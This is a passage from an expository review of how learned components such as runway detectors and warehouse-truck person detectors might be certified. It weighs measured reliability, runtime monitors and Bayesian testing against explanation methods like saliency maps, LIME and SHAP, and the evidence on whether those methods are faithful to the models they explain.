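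No larger survey of certifiers appears to exist. Other studies have mostly involved developers, and they support the claim that explanations help developers. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites earlier research by Bhatt and co-authors, who found that engineers in many fields use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) describes a study at Daimler Truck in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked on explainability requirements for a legally required driver-assistance function. The researchers had not yet finished their analysis or tested the resulting framework with practitioners. The participants had experience of AI projects and of writing requirements, so this study will not show what certifiers would accept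 either.

### Who answers for a wrong explanation

Certifiers habitually assume that evidence is correct if it conforms to the standard, which is a problem however many interviewees mentioned it. The assumption works well for a brake test. If the recorded stopping distance is wrong, either someone falsified it or an instrument was faulty. The certifier can ask for a repeat test, and a laboratory can calibrate the instrument against a known length.

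An engineer can run an explanation tool as instructed, report its output honestly, and still submit a false account of the network. Repeating the procedure may just produce the same heatmap, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with. Experiments in which explanation methods contradict one another suggest that this happens in practice.

Suppose a manufacturer submits heatmaps that seem to show that the network in a driverless warehouse truck responds to people. In fact the network responds to something else, and the truck injures a worker. The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) states that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare its technical documentation, including material on interpretability. But the manufacturer might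 reply that it used a widely accepted method and reported the results truthfully.

The developers of the explanation tool might have an even better defence. In aviation, if a tool replaces a check that engineers would otherwise make and nobody verifies its output, the engineers must first qualify the tool by showing that it meets its own requirements. An attribution tool could pass, because it computes a defined quantity and engineers can test whether the code computes it correctly. The mistake in the truck's case would be the conclusion someone drew from that quantity.

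The certifier may have followed the rules too. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes two routes to approval under the AI Act: either the provider assesses its own system, or a notified body, an accredited outside organisation, neutrally assesses whether the system meets the requirements. On the first route, no outsider looks at the heatmaps before the product goes on sale. On the second, the notified body might check that the heatmaps are present and in the required form, and assume they are correct. If the standard accepted heatmaps without requiring proof of their accuracy, the people who wrote it share the blame.

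A court could still hold one of these parties liable, but that would not have prevented the accident. To prevent it, someone must have a duty to validate the explanation before anyone relies on it. The manufacturer is best placed to do this because it has the model and the data. The certifier could then review the validation, but this only works if a method for validating explanations exists.

### What an authority and an operator need

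Engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms had already discussed this problem in a French white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). They considered only models that finish learning before they enter service. They wrote that explanations let people understand a system, and that someone who understands it can work out how it will behave without relying on experiments.

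They identify two purposes for explanations in certification. One is to give the authority confidence. If engineers could explain a model precisely and relate its behaviour clearly to the task, the authority could assess the design with a proper understanding of it. But they warn that engineers have no guarantee of obtaining such explanations, and that the field lacks concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. They suggest that a causal model of the network might help, but add that a sufficiently complete one could replace the network, which is close to Rudin's argument for readable models.

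The other purpose is to help people operate the system. What people need from an explanation differs across the white paper's three levels of autonomy.

| Level of autonomy | Who needs the explanation | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The system works without human intervention | Investigators after a failure | The root cause, and which other situations the fault affects |
| The system can hand control to an operator | The operator, at very short notice | Why they must take over, what the system could not solve, and what they can do |
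| An operator supervises the system and can overrule it | A driver or a doctor, for example | For the driver, which object caused the decision; for the doctor, why the model chose this diagnosis over the others |

An operator who must take over quickly doesn't need to know the model's internal logic, and Delseny and colleagues say that trying to understand it could even be counterproductive. An explanation that suits the operator may therefore contain far too little detail for the authority.

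Explanations of a handover may also be easier to certify. The white paper suggests that established methods of testing systems with human operators could be used to assess them. A certifier could watch drivers in a simulator and count how often they take over correctly. She would judge the explanation by its effect on drivers, as she would a warning light, without having to accept it as an account of the network.

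The white paper does not settle whether, or how far, certification needs explainability, or when an explanation is acceptable. It is more definite about the role of explanations after a failure. They may help engineers find the cause, but the engineers will presumably still have to show that their correction works.

### From a suspicious heatmap to a certificate

The warehouse truck also illustrates how developers and certifiers might divide the work. Suppose the network misses only 1% of the people in the manufacturer's test images, but an engineer notices that the heatmaps mostly highlight the floor. She finds that nearly all the training photographs of people come from the loading bay, which has a yellow floor, and that the empty scenes come from aisles with grey floors. The test images have the same flaw, so a network that only detects yellow floors would score well. Delseny and colleagues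 mention a well-known real case in which snow in the background influenced the classification of wolves and huskies.

So far the engineer only has a suspicion, so she tests it by photographing 200 people in the aisles. The network misses 60 of them. This would be evidence of a fault even if the heatmaps were wrong. If the network had found all 200, she could have dropped the idea with little effort wasted.

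She adds photographs of people in the aisles and of the empty loading bay, then retrains the network. The new heatmaps highlight people's upper bodies, which looks like an improvement. But everyone in the photographs wears an orange safety vest. The heatmaps can't show whether the network responds to the person or the vest, so it might still miss a visitor in a dark coat.

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, treats explanations cautiously for this reason. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the company's audit method, which uses explanation methods to detect failures. The paper argues that current methods may help reveal that a model uses "incorrect" features, such as watermarks, but can't establish that it uses the "correct" ones. The audit depends instead on a statistical definition of the conditions of use, minimum performance requirements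 based on risk, and tests on independently sampled data. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) notes that TÜV Austria does not publish its full catalogue of requirements. Outsiders therefore can't check how its auditors weigh explanations in practice.

Suppose the certifier requires the truck's network to miss fewer than 1% of people, with a laser scanner as a second safeguard. She has someone collect new images of people at random from the full range of operating conditions, including visitors without vests. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of no misses in n images would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. A network that finds the person in all 299 images therefore meets the requirement with 95% confidence.

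Test results for the original network don't count, because retraining changed its weights. Repeated retraining causes another difficulty. An inadequate network can pass by luck up to 5% of the time, so a manufacturer that keeps submitting new versions has a growing chance of getting a bad one approved:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75% after two versions

1 − 0.95³ = 14.26% after three

Schweighofer and colleagues propose, as one solution, dividing the 5% among the versions in advance. If the certifier plans for two versions and allows 2.5% for each, the first must find the person in each of 368 images. If it fails, the second must do the same with 368 new images. The total risk of approving an inadequate network then stays within 5%.

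The certifier can decide without looking at a heatmap, but the engineer's discovery can still improve her assessment. She now knows to ask for enough test images from both kinds of floor. She can also treat the record of the fault and its correction as evidence of a competent development process, which certifiers already examine. The original heatmap doesn't have to be faithful for that purpose, because the 60 missed people confirmed the fault.

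### Explanations as one piece of evidence among several

Some of the interviewees wanted explanations to play a larger role, counting directly towards approval alongside other evidence. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), who all work for the chip company Nvidia, asked which explanations could count as such evidence for self-driving cars. They derived 19 criteria from three ISO publications and one set of academic guidance, then judged whether six types of explanation could in principle meet each criterion.

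A hazard analysis, for example, has to trace a chain of cause and effect from a condition such as glare to a dangerous manoeuvre. SHAP produces a ranked list of features, which doesn't contain such a chain, however accurate it is. SHAP failed nine of the 19 criteria outright, while a structural causal model, which represents causes and effects as a diagram of arrows, failed none.

The researchers assigned these scores using their own judgement, and they acknowledge that a less strict reading of "causal" in the standards would favour causal methods less. They also stress that an explanation can have the right form and still be wrong. For example, they tested one driving model on 1,996 real driving clips, to which they applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain and excess brightness. At the strictest statistical threshold, their causal model connected only three of the seven to changes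 in the car's planned path, while a simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips detected an effect for all seven.

SHAP gave mixed results on silent failures, in which the planned path changed by more than a metre but the driving model's written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP placed the disturbance among its five most important features in 52.9% of the cases the researchers examined. In one of the others, extra brightness shifted the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that such a method can be useful for screening and as supporting evidence, but should not be the main evidence of cause and effect.

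Suppose 20 of 100 detectors rely on a dangerous shortcut such as floor colour, and such a screen exposes half of the shortcuts without raising any false alarms. It would flag ten detectors and clear 90, ten of which would still rely on a shortcut. A clean result would therefore reduce the risk that a detector relies on a shortcut from 20% to about 11%, which is useful but far from enough for approval.

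The certifier can make this calculation only if she knows how often the method finds a fault when there is one. Researchers can estimate that rate by planting faults, as Priyadershi and colleagues did with their disturbances, although an accidental shortcut may be harder to find than a planted one. She must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the manufacturer produced the heatmaps and the test scores from the same photographs, with a safety vest in every one, the vests could make both look misleadingly reassuring.

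## The view that measured reliability and monitoring are enough

Some philosophers and engineers think that, to certify a learned component, manufacturers should normally measure how often it fails in its conditions of use and add monitors and backups for the remaining failures. Explanations would be optional, so the certifier of the warehouse truck could decide whether to approve the truck's network by counting misses in freshly sampled images, without looking at a heatmap.

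### Reliability without understanding

Medicine already works partly like this, because doctors prescribe some drugs on evidence that they work, without fully understanding how. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

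London adds that plausible theories have often misled doctors. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma base this position on reliabilism in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Reliabilism is the view that people have good reason for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. Someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree outside without knowing any optics. Under their "computational reliabilism", a doctor can likewise have good reason to believe an algorithm's output if there is evidence that the algorithm is reliable. This evidence can come from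 validation, robustness tests, the track record of similar systems and expert knowledge.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar practical conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults.

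The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a difficult case for this view, because tests at the same hospitals would have confirmed its rule. A reliabilist can reply that those tests measured survival with the usual hospital care, while the hospitals needed to know who would survive at home. A trial of home treatment would have exposed the error, but patients might have died in it, whereas reading the rule exposed the error more quickly and without harming anyone.

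Another objection concerns what counts as "the process". A detector that finds 99.9% of all runways may find only 90% of snow-covered ones. A snow-covered runway belongs to both groups, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which rate applies. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and certifiers face it when they decide how finely to divide the operational design domain.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug is chemically the same in every hospital and human bodies change slowly, so trial results usually remain valid for years. A new camera can change all of a network's inputs overnight. Someone who understands the network may be able to predict whether this matters. Otherwise, its reliability has to be measured again. Drug regulators also rely on more than trials. They require laboratory studies first and collect reports of side effects after approval.

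### Defining and sampling the conditions of use

A network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so its faults are systematic, like those of other software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, still defines a failure probability for such a network by treating the inputs as random, which makes this probability equal to the model's true error. The probability depends on the operating conditions as well as the network, so developers have to state how common each condition is.

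Schweighofer and colleagues also require a rule for drawing test samples. Their example is a system that detects scratches on painted metal parts. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the system is right about 85% of the blue parts but only 5% of the red ones. It scores 69% on a random sample and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the sampling rule to interpret either one.

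Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software with neural networks, worked with EASA on learning assurance, a procedure for justifying confidence in a component learned from data. Developers define the operating conditions, collect data, then train and check a model. They then install the model on the aircraft's computer and check it again.

According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the resulting guarantees depend on the development data and the inputs in service being independent samples from the same distribution. This is hard to check for images. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so developers compare simpler properties such as brightness or altitude. These comparisons can reveal that the data are unrepresentative, but they cannot prove that the data are representative.

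Daedalean also tested a landing system with the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, divided the possible positions of the aircraft relative to the runway into 1,000 cells and found that they had data for about 700. Most of the empty cells were positions that are dangerous to fly. They also lacked data for desert landscapes and runways wider than 50 metres, and concluded that their data were not complete enough. Defining the operating conditions and tracing them to the network remains a key challenge, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

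### What a sample can prove

Given a representative sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. For n independent samples and any margin ε,

Pr(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 samples.

If a network is wrong on 2% of these samples, a certifier can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%. The size and structure of the network don't appear in the formula, so the result is equally valid for a network that nobody understands.

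This guarantee requires the developers to have fixed the network before the test. If they use the same samples to choose the best of 100 networks, they need about 41,500 samples for the same guarantee to cover whichever one they choose. The samples must also be independent, which consecutive frames from one landing are not. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets. The same patients appeared in both, so the network could score well by recognising individual patients. When the researchers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set, the network's performance fell.

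Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient for rare failures, requiring 184 million samples for a margin of 0.0001. A run without any failures, like the truck's 299 images, is more informative. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, the calculation used for the truck requires about 30,000 failure-free landings. In 2023, the cargo airline of Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, operated more than 400 flights a week, so it could record that many landings in about 75 weeks.

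Catastrophic failures are a different matter, because aviation allows at most about one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, this falls to 5% only when

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours,

or about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, without a single failure or any change to the software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this point about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Certifiers accept such software because of the way engineers develop and check it, and that argument is harder to make for a network.

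### A statistical case for a runway detector

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), a team of Xwing engineers and a Stanford researcher, base their argument for certification on measurement. They deliberately leave the network unexplained because, they argue, there are too many network designs, changing too quickly, for certifiers to examine each one. They also argue that restricting engineers to readable models would reduce performance and, with it, possible gains in safety. They accept that explanations may help with debugging, but consider them unnecessary for certification.

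The detector is one part of a landing system that can also use GPS and radio guidance. Missing the runway therefore counts as a "major" failure rather than a catastrophic one, and the limit is one failure in 10,000 approaches. A separate team keeps the certification images, tests the developers' model on them and returns only the results, so the developers cannot tune the network to the test. The 3,488 certification images come from only nine flights. If failures affect whole flights, nine flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate per flight is below 28%.

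Durand and colleagues estimate the failure probability with simulated approaches instead. Their algorithm chooses a distance and an approach angle, runs the detector on the simulated view, and fits a model that predicts where else the detector will fail. It then picks the distance and angle where another test would be most useful. After testing, it weights the predicted failures by how often each distance and angle should occur in service.

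They stopped after 33 steps to show what an applicant could do about a bad result. The estimate at that point was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. One remedy was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. Under their assumed distribution of distances, this excludes about 18% of cases, which another system would have to handle.

The method needs far fewer tests than random sampling, but its estimate is only as good as the simulator and the fitted model. Durand and colleagues propose checking both with real flights at the points the algorithm selects. They also report that EASA considers a failure probability necessary but not sufficient for approval.

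### Redundancy and runtime monitors

Monitoring can make a failure much less dangerous. In Balduzzi and colleagues' hazard analysis of fully autonomous landing, undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic because the aircraft may fly into the ground. Wrong guidance is only a minor failure if another system detects it and can land the aircraft another way. The monitor then needs the strictest level of assurance, since losing it can also be catastrophic.

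Such a monitor does not have to explain the network. Durand and colleagues' monitor checks whether the detected corners form a plausible runway, whether that runway is the expected one, and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. Other systems compare the estimated position with GPS.

Suppose the network gives wrong guidance on one approach in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1% of wrong outputs. If the two fail independently, the probability of undetected wrong guidance is

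10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose that 10% of the network's failures have a cause, such as fog, that also disables the monitor. The probability becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵,

which is almost 11 times higher. A monitor ten times better at catching the other failures would reduce this only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers would gain more by removing the shared cause, for example by using a sensor that works in fog.

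Failures often share a cause. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test inputs through 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Networks trained on the same data may share even more weaknesses. During one of Daedalean's test flights, the guidance was slightly wrong because the runway database contained an error. A second network using the same database would probably have given the same wrong guidance.

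Repeated observations cause the same difficulty. Pai analyses a warning system that looks for a "no entry" sign in 12 consecutive images. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the system needs at least six detections. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000. If a dirty lens causes the misses, the network may miss the sign in all 12 images, and the system could overlook one sign in ten.

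If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs, then in 10,000 approaches it will raise about 100 false alarms for a single real failure, and pilots would soon learn to distrust it. Engineers therefore have to measure both missed failures and false alarms. Schweighofer and colleagues list failing to test such safeguards in isolation as a typical mistake they encountered. They require separate test data for each kind of abnormal input developers identify.

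### Combining tests with prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the amount of testing needed. Peter Bishop and co-authors developed it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Suppose a proof or design analysis makes a certifier 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault. She does not know how often the program would fail if it had one, so she assumes the worst case for her conclusion. That is a failure rate just above the permitted limit, because testing would detect a higher rate more easily.

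Let θ be her initial confidence and λ the limit. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the program exceeds the limit is at most

(1 − θ)e^(−λT) / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)].

The table gives the testing needed to reduce this to 5% when the limit is one failure in a billion hours.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.94 billion | 336,000 |
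| 80% | 1.56 billion | 178,000 |
| 90% | 0.75 billion | 85,000 |
| 94% | 0.19 billion | 22,000 |

At 95% she would need no tests. For such a strict limit, nearly all the assurance has to come from the proof or analysis.

The calculation is more favourable for the probability of a failure in the next hour. That probability is at most (1 − θ)/(θeT), where θ is the initial confidence, T is the number of failure-free hours and e is about 2.718. With 90% initial confidence, this limit falls to one in a billion after 41 million failure-free hours. A large fleet could accumulate these hours in a few years, but only after a certifier had allowed it to fly.

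Nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that a camera-based runway detector never makes a dangerous mistake, but that confidence is more realistic for a simple monitor with a formal proof. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use confidence in the monitor to estimate the risk of the combined system. If the detector is wrong once in 10,000 times and the certifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, she can multiply the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that a wrong output goes uncaught. She has to assume that her doubts about the detector and the monitor are unrelated, but not that they fail on different inputs, because a perfect monitor catches every wrong output.

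### Unrepresentative data, changed conditions and rare events

Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits that developers often define the conditions of use badly. Typical mistakes included testing a system only on data from German-speaking countries before using it across Europe, and imitating difficult conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images.

A model can perform much worse in a hospital than its developer reported. The software company Epic reported AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital, Andrew Wong and co-authors measured 0.63 and found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Supporters of measurement can point out that an independent measurement exposed the problem, but hospitals were already using the model by then. The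 case therefore supports measuring locally before deployment.

Conditions can also change after a sound test. Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.01% of approaches in clear weather and 5% in snow. If 1% of approaches are in snow, it fails on about 0.06% of all approaches. If the airline moves north and the share of snow approaches rises to 20%, the same detector fails on about 1%. An airline that had measured the two rates separately could have predicted the increase from weather records.

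Monitoring would reveal it too, because at 400 approaches a week, failures would rise from about one a month to four a week. However, someone has to recognise each failure. After a landing, engineers can compare the detector's output with the recorded position of the aircraft. If a warehouse truck fails to detect a person who then steps out of the way, there may be no record. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which assessed monitoring during operation and plans for handling failures, still calls for more research into real-time monitoring and new standards.

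Rare events are the hardest problem for this view. If something occurs once in a million approaches and always makes the network fail, there is a 97% chance that it won't occur in 30,000 test landings. Yet it would cause a thousand times as many failures as a limit of one per billion approaches allows. Engineers can simulate the rare events they have thought of, or add a backup with different weaknesses, which may also help with unforeseen events.

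Explanations may help testers think of events to include. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter after training on images of a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast. They suggest using explanation methods to look for such unwanted associations and to check whether developers have identified the operating conditions correctly. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that these methods can't establish how a network will perform on new data. But a tester who knows about the mast can try the detector on cones, tents and church spires before it is used in flight.

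## Whether explanations are true of the model they explain

A heatmap that prompts a tester to test with traffic cones can be useful even if it describes the network inaccurately, but a manufacturer who submits a heatmap as evidence that there is no fault needs it to be accurate.

The heatmap's value depends on how often faulty networks produce equally reassuring heatmaps. In the earlier example of 100 detectors, a method that exposed half of the dangerous shortcuts cut the risk of one from 20% to about 11%. A method that exposed none would have left the risk at 20%, however convincing its heatmaps. A certifier who doesn't know how often faulty networks produce reassuring heatmaps therefore can't rely on one. The doubts about SHAP that experts raised with Fresz and colleagues reflect experiments and theorems going back to 2018.

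### How the common methods work

Suppose the warehouse truck's network scores an image for the presence of a person using only two features, the person's shape x₁ and a safety vest x₂. Each ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and

score = min(1, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂).

A person in a vest scores 1. Without the vest, the same person would score 0.8.

Gradient saliency measures how fast the score S changes when one input changes very slightly:

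∂S/∂xᵢ.

An image has one such number per pixel, and the heatmap shows their sizes. For the person in a vest, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ is 1.4, well above the cap of 1, so slight changes to x₁ or x₂ don't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients avoids these zeros by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0, it assigns 0.57 to the shape and 0.43 to the vest.

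LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It makes altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model, called a local surrogate, to the results, usually giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on the settings. If the copies differ only slightly from the original, both coefficients in this example are 0, but if the copies switch each feature fully on or off and all four combinations count equally, the vest's coefficient is 0.4. LIME also generates the copies randomly, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

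SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others take baseline values. With p features, feature j receives

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

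where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. This is the average change in output when feature j joins the others, over every order in which the features could join. Two features have two possible orders. If the vest comes first, the score rises from 0 to 0.6. If it comes second, the score rises from 0.8 to 1. The vest therefore gets (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, and the shape gets (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one solution among additive methods of this type has a certain set of desirable properties. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

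| Question about the vest | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the score change if the vest fades slightly? | Gradient | 0 |
| How much does the score fall if the vest disappears? | Running the network again | 0.2 |
| How much does the vest add, averaged over both orders? | Shapley value | 0.4 |
| How much does the vest add as both features fade in together? | Integrated gradients | 0.43 |

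All four answers are correct. Defenders of explanation methods can fairly say that many apparent contradictions are like this. But a certifier who took 0.4 as the loss from removing the vest would overestimate that loss by a factor of two.

### Early tests of heatmaps

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, and these networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new images.

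Plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did not change even as the researchers randomised more and more of the network. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a network nor training data. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The outline of a runway in a heatmap might therefore come from the image and not from anything the network has learned.

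*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't disqualify a method for every use. Passing is also weak evidence, because a picture of random numbers computed from the weights would pass too, since it would change whenever the weights did.

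Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods contradict one another. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 top-ranked words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large patches (rank correlation 0.90). The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

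Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. The methods may well have answered different questions, but few of the practitioners chose a method to suit their question.

Agreement between explanation methods wouldn't show that their explanations are true of the model either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, so agreement can be a product of the training. Developers can also manipulate explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019).

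### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone could use attribution scores alone to answer a simple question about a model, such as whether raising one feature would raise or lower the output. They measured success by two rates. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both had to hold for every model the user might encounter. They proved that for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

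specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, which already reaches this limit. In the worst case, then, the scores tell a certifier nothing.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if each feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

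Suppose two detectors, networks A and B, each take one input, the brightness of the image. Both score 0.2 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.8 at the image's brightness of 5. At 5, A's score is still rising with brightness, while B's peaked at 4 and is now falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, for both networks. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a brighter image would raise or lower the score.

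The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either of the two behaviours near the input with bends elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues used the second assumption to prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, there is a model with both. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption, but linear models don't.

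The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, and gradients correctly predict the effect of a small enough change. It also concerns worst-case networks, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, however, while people who read heatmaps usually look at whole regions.

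Finally, the theorem applies to a user who sees only the scores. Someone who can run the model can change the feature and observe the result. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the feature is a watermark of ten pixels and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method can test a specific suspicion but can't search through everything a camera might see.

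When two features carry nearly the same information, as two adjacent temperature sensors might, one trained network may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if the two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, a single importance ranking used for all such networks can match a network's own ranking of them at most half the time. A manufacturer who retrains a network therefore can't assume that the old explanation still applies.

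### Whether newer measures and methods do better

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing or keeping the features that an explanation highlights. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the highlighted features are removed, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when everything else is removed, so a smaller drop is better. The two measures can favour different explanations. Suppose a runway detector's score is 0.8 if at least one runway edge is visible, plus 0.2 if the threshold markings are visible. For an image showing both edges and the markings, one explanation highlights the left edge and another highlights the markings. Comprehensiveness favours the markings, because removing them lowers the score by 0.2, while removing the left edge changes nothing as long as the right edge is visible. Sufficiency favours the left edge, because keeping only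 that edge lowers the score by 0.2, while keeping only the markings lowers it by 0.8.

| Highlighted feature | Score without it | Score with nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Threshold markings | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The markings are the better explanation when judged by comprehensiveness, because the right edge makes up for the loss of the left one, but the left edge is better when judged by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors.

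Removing a feature also means putting something in its place, such as black pixels, noise or a plausible replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that some measures are trivial to pass. If the measure is whether the scores add up to the change in output, every complete method passes by definition, including those covered by the impossibility theorem. A manufacturer could therefore find a measure that makes its explanation look good in many cases, unless someone else chooses the measure in advance.

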